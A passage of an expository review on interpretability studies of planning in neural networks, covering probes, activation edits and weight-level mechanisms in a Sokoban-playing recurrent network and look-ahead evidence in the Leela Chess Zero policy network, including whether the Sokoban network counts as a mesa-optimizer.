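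Another set of levels has a box next to a target at the entrance to a corridor, and a second box and target at the far end. Pushing the first box onto its target blocks the corridor, although it looks like a good move. The network needed no thinking steps to solve at least half of these levels when the corridor was 2 squares long, two steps when it was 10, and three when it was 14, or about one more step for every four squares. The probes showed a route growing back from the far end, and the planned push changed once the route reached the entrance. This fits a plan that spreads across the board and affects the first move only when it reaches the entrance.

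Other examples show the network revising poor plans. In one, the first planned route took a box down a short corridor, where it would have blocked the player's way to another box. Within a few ticks, the network replaced this route with a longer one. In another example, the plan sent two boxes to the same target for the first three ticks. One of them could reach no other target, and the network then changed the other box's route. The network does not always resolve such conflicts. Taufeeque and colleagues show a level in which it keeps trying to put two boxes on one target.

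Bush and colleagues count such revisions as evaluation, but in most of these examples the first route was unworkable, so the network may have repaired it without ranking two workable routes.

Removing a wall during a level is a better test of ranking, because the old route still works and a shorter one becomes available. Bush and colleagues show five examples, in which the network switched to the shorter route three times and kept the longer one twice. It switched in both examples where the wall disappeared after the first step, in one of the two where it disappeared after the second, and not in the one where it disappeared after the third. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network may treat some routes as complete and stop searching. Five examples are too few to establish this, but a network that always compared the lengths of the available routes should have switched every time.

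The network even formed routes on boards with no player, where it could not carry out any plan. From examples like these, Bush and colleagues infer that the network searches for a feasible route from a box to a target. A route is either feasible or not, so feasibility alone could not determine which of two feasible routes the network chooses.

### Redirecting the network

To test whether the network uses these routes, Bush and colleagues edited its activations. They built 200 levels in which the player could take a short or a long path to the boxes, and 200 in which one box could take a short or a long route to its target. Without edits, the network took the short option. They then added the probe's vector for "never" to squares on the short route, and at the start of the long route they added the vector for a direction of travel. They counted an edit as successful if the network solved the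 level by the long route.

Depending on the layer, the edits succeeded in 90% to 99% of the levels with two player paths and in 56% to 81% of those with two box routes. Edits using random directions of similar size succeeded in 28% to 34% of the player-path levels and 4% to 32% of the box-route levels. After successful edits, the probes generally showed a new route on the board as well as a different first move.

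In another 200 levels, the network had to avoid blocking a corridor, and it solved none of them without thinking time. Marking the corridor's entrance as a square the player would step on let it solve many of them. This edit worked very well in the second layer, even though it didn't directly change anything about the box. The network moved the box out of the way, which suggests that it checks the player's path against the boxes' routes.

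These edits show that the network acts on its plan, but they don't show how it chose the plan. Marking the short route "never" removes it, so the network no longer chooses between two open routes. The long route also may not have been in the activations before the edit.

### Tests on harder levels

Taufeeque and colleagues ran a similar test on the hard set, with far more cases and a more precise edit. They used the formula given earlier, which moves the activations just far enough for the probe's output to reach a chosen level α, and set the outputs for the other answers to zero. Bush and colleagues had added a fixed vector instead. Taufeeque and colleagues searched for the α that worked best for each probe and measured how often the edit changed the network's behaviour in the predicted way.

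| What the probe predicts | F1 | Causal effect, average | Causal effect, best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction a box leaves a square | 86.4% | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction the player leaves a square | 72.3% | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Which box moves next | 74.2% | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Which target gets a box next | 54.3% | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The box probe predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps ahead, and it was the only probe whose edits often changed the network's behaviour. Taufeeque and colleagues noticed that its edits tended to fail when the new push would have got a box stuck, so they added the best-case measure. For each box, they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any worked without creating an obvious deadlock.

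The best-case figure doesn't confirm their explanation, because at least one of three tries would succeed more often than a single try even if the explanation were wrong. If each try had an independent 49.3% chance of working, at least one would work about 87% of the time. Taufeeque and colleagues also offer a second explanation. They edited only one square at a time, so the rest of the board still represented the old route and the edited activations were inconsistent with each other.

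Bush and colleagues found success rates of up to 99%, far above the player probe's 7.1%, but they used levels they had built with a second path available. They also marked the short path "never" and repeated that marking at every step. On hard levels, the player's path depends mostly on which box it has to push next, so changing one step of the path may have little effect if the boxes' routes stay the same. Both teams concluded that the network mainly plans box movements and fits the player's path around them.

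At the start of a cycle of pacing, the box probe's F1 was about 51%, compared with 68% at the same point in levels where the player was not pacing. F1 then rose by 0.96 percentage points per step during cycles and by 0.60 outside them. This fits the idea that the network paces when its plan is unfinished, although a worse plan also has more room to improve.

Taufeeque and colleagues also replaced the network's output stage, which accepts only 10 × 10 boards, with probes for the next move. The rest of the network could then play on larger boards. It solved 64 of 484 levels larger than 10 squares in both directions, including some with more than four boxes. This suggests that much of the planning takes place in the layers that update the board square by square.

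### Looking for a second plan and its value

None of these results shows the network holding two plans and comparing them. Taufeeque and colleagues looked for this directly and did not find it.

The researchers first looked for simultaneous plans. In one level, the probe predicted that a box would go down and then right, and later predicted a different route. They saw this as some evidence that the network considers more than one plan. But the routes appeared one after the other, and the researchers found no sign of simultaneous plans or of a mechanism for choosing between plans.

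They also built a level with two equally good paths for the player. The network went right for three steps, came back and went left. When they edited its activations to favour one path on the first step, it kept to that path. The network may have held both paths from the start, or it may have dropped one and built the other.

Next they looked for the values of plans by training a probe to predict the critic's estimate of future reward from the activations of the whole board. The probe accounted for 97.7% to 99.7% of the variation in that estimate, but it may only have been counting squares on the player's planned path. Each step reduces the reward by 0.1, so the number of steps left almost determines the estimate.

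To find a separate value for each plan, the researchers trained probes to predict the critic's estimate from single squares. These probes accounted for 41.0% to 79.2% of the variation in the estimate. The researchers checked the predictions by eye and found no pattern matching the values of different plans. The critic gives one number for the whole position, so the probes were never trained on the value of a rejected plan. They could have found such values only if the network stored them in much the same form as the critic's estimate.

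Finally, they compared the number of thinking steps the network needed on each level with the number of positions explored by A*, the route-finding program described earlier. The two were only weakly related. This is evidence against a search like A*, but a network that extends many routes in the same tick could search more positions without needing more thinking time. The Sokoban network's thinking time did increase with the length of the best solution.

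Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search in the sense defined earlier, but they thought it might search using a different heuristic from the one they gave A*. In 2025, some of these researchers revised the finding about simultaneous plans after studying the network's weights.

Taufeeque and colleagues may have seen only one plan at a time partly because of how they trained the probes. The labels came from moves the network actually made, so detecting a rejected route counted as a mistake. The probes also gave only one answer per square, so they could not show two routes for the same box that left a square in different directions. Finally, they left the first five steps of each level out of the training data because the plan was still forming, but competing plans would be most likely to coexist during those steps.

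### What probes and edits can establish

A probe can predict well by reading a part of the network that has no effect on behaviour. Suppose two channels always hold the same number, but only the first affects which way a box goes. A probe that reads only the second will predict the box's move just as well, but using that probe to edit the network will not change the move. Taufeeque and colleagues trained their probes with a penalty that pushes many weights to zero, so a probe could easily end up reading only one of two matching channels. A weak causal effect, such as the player probe's, therefore doesn't prove that the network doesn't use the information.

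The network has channels that carry information similar to what the probes read. Taufeeque and colleagues found that single channels predicted the next move about as well as probes that could read all the channels. Studying what each channel connects to is one way to find out which of them affect behaviour.

Bush and colleagues mainly compared their probes with probes that saw only the picture of one square or a 3 × 3 patch, whereas the network's activations at a square can draw on the whole board. Even an untrained network would mix information from neighbouring squares, which a probe might use. Running the same probes on an untrained network would show how much of their accuracy comes from this mixing. Bush and colleagues did something close to this by training new probes on versions of the network saved every million steps early in training. The scores rose as training went on, so the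 network's design cannot account for all of the final accuracy.

Edits can also exaggerate how much a direction matters. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) studies methods that learn which part of a language model's activations to copy from one run into another. In one example about a film review, copying a single learned direction changed the model's answer three times as much as copying the whole state that contained it.

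Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that, for changes small enough that their effects are proportional to their size, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. If copying the whole state has an effect of 1 and copying one direction has an effect of 3, copying the rest must have an effect of −2. Training a method to produce the largest possible effect favours directions like this, where the rest of the state has the opposite effect. When they instead trained the method to match the effect of replacing the whole input, most of the excess effect disappeared.

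The Sokoban probes are less exposed to this problem because researchers trained them to predict labels, not to change behaviour. But Taufeeque and colleagues chose the α that gave the largest effect, so their causal figures measure how often a well-tuned edit can redirect a box, not how much the probe's direction contributes when the network runs normally. Researchers could estimate that contribution by copying everything stored at a box's square from a run in which the box goes the other way. If the probe's edit changes the move more often than the full copy does, the network's normal activity doesn't account for the difference.

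## How the Sokoban network settles on one plan, read from its weights

The Sokoban probes were trained on moves that the network went on to make, so they were poorly suited to finding a route it rejected. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) instead examined the network's channels one at a time and then read the weights that connect them. These weights are the same on every level, so a mechanism in them should also operate on untested levels. They described this work in *Interpreting learned search*, the first version of *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, which is the paper with the two-route level.

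### Where the plan is stored

The network's main internal state has 96 channels, 32 in each of its three layers, and each channel holds one number for every square of the board. Taufeeque and colleagues inspected all 96 and could label most of them. In a box-down channel, for example, a strong activation on a square means the player will later push a box down from that square. Twenty channels represent box moves this way, ten represent the player's moves, and 29 combine several directions. The researchers call these 59 the path channels. Of the other 37, eight mostly mark targets, eight pass the next move to the output stage, and 21 have no clear meaning.

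Each direction has several channels, partly because two boxes may have to cross the same square at different times. Short-term channels represent roughly the next 10 steps, and long-term channels represent steps from about 10 to 50. Suppose one box has to go right from a square and another later has to go down from it. A long-term channel holds "down" for the second box while the short-term "right" channel keeps "down" out of the short-term channels. Once the first box has moved, this inhibition ends and "down" enters the short-term channel. Two active directions on one square may therefore be consecutive parts of one plan rather than rival plans.

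Taufeeque and colleagues tested whether the network keeps its plan in the path channels by erasing those channels' memory. They ran the network on the previous picture of the board, starting from a blank state, and substituted the resulting activations for the real ones. The affected channels lost what they had built up over earlier steps but kept what the network could compute in a single step. Erasing the memory of all 59 path channels lowered the solve rate on medium levels by 57.6%, while erasing that of the 37 other channels lowered it by 10.5%. Because erasing more channels might do more damage whatever they contain, they also tested 37 path channels chosen at random, and the solve rate fell by 41.3%. Most of the long-term plan is therefore in the path channels, although the other channels also carry something useful from step to step.

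The researchers then edited channels according to their labels to make the player take a different action. They tested this on 10,000 moves and compared the results with those of the probes from 2024.

| What the researchers used for the edit | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Channels that spread the next move across the board | 99.7% |
| Channels that mark the next move at the player's square | 98.9% |
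| Box and player path channels | 88.1% |
| Box path channels | 86.3% |
| Player path channels | 53.2% |
| Box probe | 82.5% |
| Player probe | 20.7% |

The top two rows give little evidence about planning, because those channels hold only the next move. For boxes, the channels do only slightly better than the probe (86.3% ± 2.1 against 82.5% ± 2.5), and the margins of error overlap. The probe figures are the best-case results that Taufeeque and colleagues reported in 2024, not the much lower averages. The best-case results are the right comparison because the channel edits also counted any alternative action as a success, but the success rate for one particular direction may be lower.

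The player channels did much better than the player probe but still succeeded only about half the time. The researchers attribute this to moves where the player was pushing a box. On those moves, the box's route determines the action and the player channels have little effect.

### How the network builds a route

The weights from one channel to another form a kernel, a 3 × 3 grid that the network applies at every square. The kernel determines how much the first channel's activations on a square and its eight neighbours contribute to the second channel's activation on that square.

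Routes begin in the encoder, the part of the network that processes the picture of the board. The encoder only multiplies and adds, so Taufeeque and colleagues could combine its layers with the weights that follow into a single 9 × 9 kernel for each connection. These kernels showed which objects on the board activate which channels. In the first layer, the kernel for a box-down channel activates squares below a box and squares above a target, where a push down would bring a box closer to the target. The kernels for "up" and "left" follow the same pattern, but the one for "right" starts routes only at the box and the player. The network therefore usually starts with short pieces of route at both ends.

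Other kernels lengthen these pieces. If a box-right channel is active on one square, a forward kernel activates the same channel on the square to the right, and a backward kernel activates it on the square to the left. Taufeeque and colleagues call these linear plan extension kernels. Turn plan extension kernels activate a channel for another direction, so a route going right can continue down.

The linear kernels have larger weights than the turn kernels, so routes tend to go straight until something blocks them. This usually saves moves, because the player has to walk round a box to push it in a new direction. After pushing a box down, for example, the player needs two extra moves before pushing it right. The kernels favour straight routes without computing how many moves a turn adds.

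Taufeeque and colleagues describe the extension kernels as a transition model because they encode where each push moves a box. The model is only partial, because the Sokoban network considers each box separately and has no unified representation of the state. A conventional search program would work out the whole position after each move, including the player and all the boxes, but this network can extend a route without representing the position at the end of it.

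The network then has to turn the box's route into moves for the player. To push a box down, the player must stand on the square above it, so a kernel copies the box-down activations into a player-down channel, shifted up by one square. The player channels have their own extension kernels, which connect the player to the box. Other channels pick out the next move on the player's square and spread it across the board for the output stage to read.

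If this account is right, changing the kernels should change how far the network can plan. The original network could solve zig-zag levels up to 15 × 15 squares but failed on larger ones, no matter how long it ran. Taufeeque and colleagues saw that activations faded as routes grew longer, probably because the network had trained only on 10 × 10 boards. When they multiplied the weights that update the main internal state by 1.2, the network could solve zig-zag levels up to 25 × 25, as well as a 40 × 40 version of a level it had previously solved only at 20 × 20. With a multiplier of 1.4 on the 40 × 40 level, the route got stuck in a loop and activations elsewhere changed chaotically.

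### How it stops and backtracks

By themselves, the kernels would extend routes past targets and into walls. The encoder and the channels that mark targets and other fixed features prevent this by adding negative activation on those squares. In one example, the box-right kernels also added activation to the squares of the box and the target, and negative contributions cancelled it.

Negative activation can also remove part of a route, because the kernels that extend routes spread it in the same way. Taufeeque and colleagues show this on a 20 × 20 level where a route grows backwards from a target and reaches a junction, where it can continue straight or turn. The stronger linear kernels extend it straight ahead until it reaches a wall and turns. It then hits a second wall, where the activation becomes negative. The negative activation spreads back along the route and weakens the straight branch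 at the junction, until the other branch becomes stronger and connects with the route growing from the box.

The researchers tested this explanation by flipping the sign of the negative activations near the second wall. The network stopped backtracking and tried to connect the route through the wall. The researchers then ran a similar test on 512 levels, in cases where a planned square's activation had fallen by more than half in one step and a neighbouring square's activation had been negative. Making the neighbour's activation positive prevented the fall in 85.1% of cases in long-term channels and 48.9% in short-term channels. Taufeeque and colleagues suggest that the short-term figure is lower because negative activations there also have other uses, such as avoiding moves that would get a box stuck.

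Backtracking depends on where a route leads, so it is the closest thing in the network to evaluating outcomes. However, it cannot determine which of two open routes the network takes.

### Two equal routes, tick by tick

In the two-route level, the box channels show both routes (down then right, and right then down) by the second of the three ticks before the player's first move. On the box's square, the activations for "down" and "right" are about equal.

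Over the next six ticks, the linear kernels lengthen both routes and the turn kernels add their corners. On the sixth tick of the level, during the computation for the second move, the network settles on "down" for the box's square. The routes keep growing until about the eighth tick, so the network seems to choose between them before both are finished.

Taufeeque and colleagues call the mechanism that settles the choice "winner-takes-all". On each square, the short-term channel for one direction subtracts from the channels for the others. The strongest channel weakens the rest, so they subtract less from it. Each channel also reinforces itself, slightly more strongly for "down" than for "right", which breaks a tie between the two. Long-term channels aren't part of this mechanism, so plans for later can persist without competing with the next push.

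A small lead can grow quickly. In an example with invented numbers, "down" starts at 1.00 and "right" at 0.95, and on each tick, each activation becomes 1.5 times itself minus 0.5 times the other. The gap doubles every tick. After five ticks it is 1.6, with "down" at 1.775 and "right" at 0.175, and on the next tick "right" drops below zero. The real network also applies a sigmoid, a function that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, which helps to shut off the losing direction.

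To test whether these connections determine which route the network chooses, Taufeeque and colleagues set the kernels between the box-down and box-right channels to zero. Both routes then stayed active. In the normal network, therefore, the losing route disappears because the other route suppresses it.

This is much better evidence of simultaneous plans than the same group had in 2024, when the probes showed one route after another. But the researchers designed the level for this purpose, and although the experiment shows that the losing route remains, it doesn't establish whether the network can carry it out. A further test would be to suppress "down" and see whether the player pushes the box along the existing route to the right.

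### What the winning activation measures

The strength of a path channel decides which direction wins, and Taufeeque and colleagues compare it to a value function. They argue that the extension kernels carry positive and negative activation along a route, so a problem at one end affects the strength at the other. Other parts of the network can also strengthen or weaken a route by adding or subtracting activation. On their account, the plan's value is the balance these influences reach across all the squares of the route, rather than a quantity held in a single variable.

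Training subtracted 0.1 from the network's reward for every step, so a value function should give a higher value to the shorter of two otherwise identical routes. Taufeeque and colleagues report that the path channels "do not capture plan length at all". Routes do lose strength on very large boards, but this is because the signal fades over distances that did not occur in training.

The critic does receive information about the plan's length. Taufeeque and colleagues think the critic probably counts the active squares in the path channels, which would fit the results of their 2024 value probes. Its estimate would then describe the plan without having helped choose it.

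The network still usually picks the shorter route, because routes grow one square at a time and a shorter one connects first. A winner-takes-all mechanism then strengthens the connected route and removes the others.

Suppose a level has one box and one target, with a 6-step route and a 10-step route between them. For simplicity, assume that every step is a push and that each route grows by one square at both ends in every round of computation. Completing the level earns 10 points, putting the box on the target earns 1, and each step subtracts 0.1. Without discounting, the total reward is 11 − 0.6 = 10.4 for the shorter route and 11 − 1.0 = 10.0 for the longer one.

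| | 6-step route | 10-step route | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total training reward | 10.4 | 10.0 | 6-step |
| Rounds needed, with nothing built yet | 3 | 5 | 6-step |
| Rounds needed, with 2 squares of the shorter route and 8 of the longer one already built | 2 | 1 | 10-step |

The first two rows agree, and ordinary levels are like them because both routes start from nothing. In the third row, the network has a head start on the longer route, so it connects that route first and gives up 0.4 points of reward. Discounting would widen the gap in reward to about 1.4 points but wouldn't change which route connects first.

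Bush and colleagues' experiment with disappearing walls may have created such head starts. In the examples where the network kept to its longer route, that route had already been growing for several ticks, which would give it an advantage unrelated to its length.

### Making the longer route win

Taufeeque and colleagues tested this on a level with a 13-step route on the left and a 7-step route on the right. They wrote both routes into the network's starting state, except for the last two squares of each, which they left for the network to fill in. Both routes reached the target, but the longer one had a stronger activation when it got there, and the winner-takes-all mechanism removed the shorter one. The researchers attribute the stronger activation to the linear extension kernels, which pass on more activation than the turn kernels.

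Taufeeque and colleagues then changed the starting state so that the longer route had three squares left and the shorter one still had two. This time the network chose the shorter route. They conclude that the network's "true value in this case" is to pick a valid plan that is closer to completion, not a shorter one.

The second result alone could mean that the network prefers the shorter route or the one closer to completion, because the winning route was both. In the first result, both routes had the same number of squares left, so closeness to completion could not decide between them. Across the two results, the routes stayed 13 and 7 steps long and only the number of missing squares on the longer one changed, yet the choice switched from the longer route to the shorter one. A comparison of total lengths would have given the same answer both times.

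The comparison doesn't show whether the network favours the route that arrives first or the one that arrives with the strongest activation, because leaving another square off the longer route delays it but may also weaken it. The result also comes from only one level, with starting states that the network might never produce itself. A useful further test would be to give the longer route fewer missing squares than the shorter one, especially if the researchers varied the strength of the written activations separately from the number of squares.

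Even so, the experiment shows that the rule that selects the route differs from the training reward. The network learned a procedure that usually finds short routes but can pick a longer one when route length no longer predicts completion time.

### Whether this makes it a mesa-optimizer

In the first version of the paper, Taufeeque and colleagues claim that their work "answers agentic mesa-optimizer existence in the affirmative". They say they can identify the network's planning process and its learned value function. They accept that this value function leaves out path length and so differs from the training reward, but they consider the difference benign.

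Before the group knew the mechanism, its 2024 post *Pacing Outside the Box*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, presented the network as a mesa-optimizer, mainly because it solved more levels with extra time to think. A commenter asked how the team knew that the network used this time to search and not just to extract more complex features from the current position, since Hubinger and colleagues require an optimizer to search internally. Replying to another comment, a team member called the network a "really good mesa-optimizer candidate" and said they still had to find out how good. The 2024 paper then concluded, with low confidence, that the network did not search in the sense defined earlier.

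The later work changes part of that answer. The network does generate several partial routes at once, select among them, and remove those it detects are blocked. But it has no score for what would happen after it carried out a plan, so it can't rank two open routes by their predicted outcomes. Instead, a fixed leaning towards "down" determined the choice in the two-route level, and in the longer-route level the choice depended on how soon or how strongly a route reached the target.

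The competition is between directions on individual squares, not between whole plans. A plan wins when the winning directions join up into a route. Taufeeque and colleagues note that storing the plan this way can make it inconsistent, and that the winner-takes-all mechanism has to suppress the conflicts.

One could object that the definition requires too much resemblance to a program written by people. In their talk on the work, Taufeeque and colleagues define search as considering many plans and picking the best by some criterion. The network qualifies if arriving first with a strong activation counts as the criterion, but a criterion that broad would also admit many systems with nothing like an objective to find. *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends*, a post about FAR.AI's earlier maze network, calls that network "technically a learned optimizer" because it can connect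 any two points in a maze, although it doesn't compare routes.

The Sokoban network reliably gets boxes onto targets, so it has something that works like a goal. Much of that goal comes from how the network builds candidate routes. The encoder starts routes at boxes and targets, the extension kernels connect them, and negative activation removes routes that fail. Nearly every route left for the final competition would put a box on a target, so the network can succeed whichever one it selects. A researcher who looked for the goal only in the selection rule would miss the part that comes from building candidates, as Shah's argument about generating candidates suggests.

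Under the definitions used here, the evidence favours calling winner-takes-all a selection rule without a selecting objective, at least for the choices that researchers have explained. The evidence is weaker for the network as a whole, because the 21 unlabelled channels seem to matter on harder levels. Taufeeque and colleagues think these channels affect actions by changing the short-term path channels. Some of the unlabelled channels could encode how good a route's outcome is, for example whether it would leave another box stuck. If so, the strength of a path channel would depend partly on an evaluation of outcomes.

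The published paper describes the result more cautiously than its first version did. The first version's full title included "a transition model and value function", and according to its abstract, the size of the activations determined when the network backtracked and which branch survived. The final title refers to "a Mechanistic Description of Planning", and in the final abstract Taufeeque and colleagues claim only "part of a learned transition model" and a "planning-like algorithm", with no mention of a value function. They had not abandoned the stronger reading, however, since their talk at the conference that published the paper still presents the network as a mesa-optimizer.

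### Other networks and unexplained choices

All these weights come from a single trained network. Taufeeque and colleagues are fairly confident that other networks of the same design would learn the same algorithm when trained on Sokoban, though they say they can't prove it. Their confidence comes partly from several teams having trained such networks and seen similar behaviour. Even if they are right, details such as the leaning towards "down" could vary, since the reward doesn't favour any direction. A network with a different architecture might learn a different algorithm.

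The original network sometimes pushes one box part of the way, moves another, and then returns to the first, which can reduce the distance the player walks. The path channels show where each box should go, but the researchers also don't know how the network decides when to switch between boxes. They haven't explained why its routes tend to grow towards boxes and targets instead of spreading in every direction, which happens only when the box and target are within about 10 to 15 squares of each other.

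Small changes to a level, such as moving the player one square or slightly reshaping an obstacle, can also change which route wins, and the new route isn't always better. Such changes might shift the activations just enough to change the outcome of a close competition, or they might affect one of the unlabelled channels. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by predicting the winning route from the path channels before the competition settles, then checking which of the remaining channels account for the failed predictions.

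## Alternative lines and overridden solutions in a chess network

The Sokoban network seems to have no score for where a plan leads, but the neural network in Leela Chess Zero, one of the strongest chess engines, has an output that looks like one. It estimates the probability that the player to move will win, draw or lose from a given position. If the network also works out future moves, it could choose between lines of play (sequences of moves by both sides) by how likely each is to win. Researchers have found evidence that it does work out future moves, and have also found thousands of positions in which its preferred move goes against its own estimate of who will win.

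### How Leela chooses a move

Leela's network is a transformer, the design behind most language models. A language model divides text into tokens (words or parts of words) and keeps a separate list of activations for each one. Leela's tokens are the 64 squares of the board, and it keeps 768 activations for each.

The network has 15 layers, each with two steps. In the first, 24 attention heads pass information between squares. For every pair of squares, a head computes a number that sets how much information passes from one to the other. These 64 × 64 = 4,096 numbers, called links here, change with the board position. In the second step, the feed-forward step, the layer processes each square separately.

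Two output heads (distinct from attention heads) then take the final activations as input. The policy head scores each move using the activations on the square a piece leaves and the square it lands on, and converts the scores of the legal moves into probabilities. The value head combines the activations on all 64 squares to estimate the chances of a win, draw or loss. Neither head feeds into the other, as with the critic and the action output in the Sokoban network.

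In a normal game, the engine doesn't just play the move with the highest policy probability. It runs a Monte Carlo tree search, a program outside the network that builds a tree of possible continuations and calls the network on each new position. At every position in the tree, the search follows the move with the highest value of

Q + c · P · √T / (1 + N).

Q is the average value of the positions the search has reached through the move, where a position's value is the probability of winning minus the probability of losing. P is the policy head's probability for the move, N is the number of visits the search has made to it, T is the total number of visits to all moves from that position, and c is a constant.

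In an example with invented numbers, c is 2 and the search has made 100 visits. A quiet move has P = 0.6, 90 visits and Q = 0, and a sacrifice has P = 0.16, 10 visits and Q = 0.5. The quiet move scores 0.13 and the sacrifice 0.79, so the next visit goes to the sacrifice. When the search ends, the engine plays the move with the most visits, so a move with a low policy probability can still be chosen if it leads to good positions.

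This program searches in the sense defined earlier, and its selecting objective is easy to state because people wrote it. Leela's training data came from games the engine played against itself using this search. The policy head learned to predict the share of visits each move received, and the value head learned to predict the result of the game. Researchers who study the policy network alone switch off the search and examine a single pass through the network. The network could predict the search's output by working out future moves internally or by recognising patterns that usually accompany good moves.

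### Finding future moves on the board

An earlier attempt to find planning in a chess network looked for whole board positions. The researchers trained a decoder to turn activations into positions, then applied it to the intermediate layers to see which positions the network might be considering. They first tried this on a network that predicted how many cells would be alive after a few steps of the Game of Life, a grid whose cells live or die by fixed rules. The decoded grids matched the true ones fairly well, with average correlations between 0.73 and 0.93.

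On a chess network built like AlphaZero, whose training method Leela follows, the decoder mostly returned the current position with pieces added or removed, apparently at random. It sometimes showed a legal queen move, but not consistently. The researchers couldn't tell whether their method had failed or the network wasn't searching. The method assumes that a network stores future positions in much the same format as the current one, but a network might store a future move without the rest of the board. The decoder had worked on the Game of Life, but each starting grid there has only one future, so that success didn't show that the decoder could find alternatives.

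Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, looked for individual moves instead. They guessed that Leela stores information about a future move on the squares involved in that move. Leela's policy network was a good one to study because it reaches a rating of over 2600 on the chess website Lichess without any search.

Jenner and colleagues tested the network on Lichess puzzles, which have one winning first move and a known best line. They count each player's turn as one move, so the player solving the puzzle makes the first and third moves and the opponent makes the second. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to the square g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White checkmates by moving a rook to h4. They kept about 22,500 puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker network did not, because these were less likely to be solvable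 with simple rules.

For each puzzle, the researchers made a second board with a small change, such as an extra pawn, that changed Leela's output greatly but the weaker network's very little. They then patched activations from the changed board's run into the original run, one square and one layer at a time, and measured how far each patch lowered the log odds of the correct move, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is that move's probability.

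In layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands (h4 in the example) lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The changed square and the square where the first move lands also matter, as expected. Patching the most influential of the other 61 squares in each puzzle lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average. Leela's choice of first move therefore depends heavily on information stored at the square where the third move will land.

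In the last layers, the landing square of the first move matters most, so information from other squares must reach it. Jenner and colleagues found an attention head that carries this information, L12H12 (head 12 in layer 12). When they set its link from the third move's landing square to the first move's landing square to zero, the log odds of the correct move fell by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. A fall of 1.5 would reduce a probability of 50% to 18%. Removing the head's other 4,095 links all at once had a much smaller effect.

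They also found heads whose links follow the way a particular piece moves, including 22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. When the third move was a rook move, they stopped the rook heads from passing on information from the square where the rook landed, except to the square it had come from. The network could still represent the move, but it was harder for it to compute what the rook would attack afterwards. In 60% of the puzzles with longer lines, this lowered the log odds by at least 1.5. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect. This suggests that the network computes some of a future move's consequences, which it would need to do to evaluate them.

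Finally, Jenner and colleagues trained a probe to predict where the third move would land. Given the first move's landing square, the probe compared the activations there with those on every other square. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on a copy of Leela with random weights, so the network's design and the probe's learning explain little of the result. But the researchers used only puzzles that Leela solved and that had one clear best line, so the figure doesn't apply to chess positions in general. Like the Sokoban probes, this one wasn't trained to detect rejected lines, and the researchers say they did not test whether Leela compares several lines.

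### Evidence for two lines at once

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the tests to longer lines and then looked for alternatives. The network represents moves as far ahead as the seventh, the player's fourth, but the evidence for that move is weak. The probe for it did only slightly better on Leela than on a network with random weights, and patching its landing square had a small effect.

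The same attention head, L12H12, also carries information back from the fifth move and sometimes the seventh. It is most active when the player moves to a square, the opponent captures there, and the player's next move lands on a different square. This pattern has a similar effect later in a line, so the network may have a general way of handling such sequences. It may also have learned a pattern specific to sacrifices. Cruz accepts that the experiments can't definitively distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

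To look for alternative lines, Cruz selected puzzles in which Leela gave each of two first moves a probability of at least 30%. After either move, the network also had to give at least 70% to one reply, and then at least 70% to one third move. The first and third moves of the two lines had to land on four different squares, so that patching could separate them. The puzzle's best line could not end in checkmate, because Leela seems to process checkmates differently. Only 609 of about four million puzzles met all the conditions.

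For two lines A and B, patching the square where B's third move lands often raised the odds of A's first move, and vice versa. Both lines therefore influence the output during the same pass through the network. Attention head L12H12 mostly linked each line's third move to its own first move, with little sign of links between the two lines. Jenner and colleagues had shown that one future line affects the network's choice, and this result is better evidence that a second line can affect it too.

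This is weaker evidence that the network compares the lines. The policy's probabilities must add up to 100%, so anything that weakens B makes A more likely, even if the network processes the two lines independently. Suppose A and B each have a probability of 45%, and all other moves share the remaining 10%. If patching lowers B's score by 1 and changes no other score, A's probability rises to about 63%. Each line may simply add support to its own first move, and the network would then choose the line with more support, whatever that support measures. This would resemble the winner-takes-all competition in the Sokoban network, although Cruz found no mechanism by which one line suppresses the other.

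The samples were also small. Cruz reports patching results for four groups of 36 to 111 puzzles, and the strength of the effect varied between groups. In about half to two thirds of the puzzles, the two first moves had noticeably different probabilities, which may have made the effects smaller. Choosing puzzles on which the output is divided also makes a second line easier to find, so we still don't know whether Leela usually represents one when one move is much more probable than the others.

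### Solutions that appear and then disappear

In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025, revised 2026), Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek followed Leela's move probabilities from layer to layer. They used a version of the logit lens, which applies a network's output head to a middle layer. Leela rescales its activations after every step, so the policy head doesn't work directly on a middle layer. The researchers therefore set the contributions of all later layers to zero, kept the rescaling, and applied the policy head to the result on all 64 squares.

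To test whether these readouts were meaningful, the policies from different layers played chess against one another. On the Elo scale, which rates players by their results, the policy read from the input scored 351. The rating rose to 1,055 after layer 9, 1,670 after layer 13 (the next-to-last, counting from 0) and 2,268 for the full network.

In a typical position, the ranking of moves has little in common with the final one until about layer 12, so the layers don't gradually become more confident about a single move. In one puzzle, the correct move was a knight sacrifice leading to checkmate. It first had the highest probability after layer 6, but a losing queen check was ahead after layers 9 and 10, and a rook move was ahead after layer 12. The knight sacrifice then regained the lead and finished with a probability of 87.5%. These are candidate first moves, and the network may not have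 computed a plan for each one.

Sandmann and colleagues call a puzzle "forgotten" when the correct first move has the highest probability after some middle layer but not in the final output. Using the same filters as Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 solved ones. They also required the full network to give each of the player's later moves a probability above 50%, given the correct earlier moves. Leela could therefore complete the solution if another player made the first move.

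A middle layer might rank the correct move first by chance, or because it ranks aggressive moves highly in general. Sandmann and colleagues therefore repeated the look-ahead tests on the forgotten puzzles.

| Test on forgotten puzzles | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Patching the third move's landing square has an unusually large effect | 85.9% of puzzles | About 5% for a random square |
| Cutting the L12H12 link removes the correct move from first place | 29.9% | 9.8% when they cut all the head's other links |
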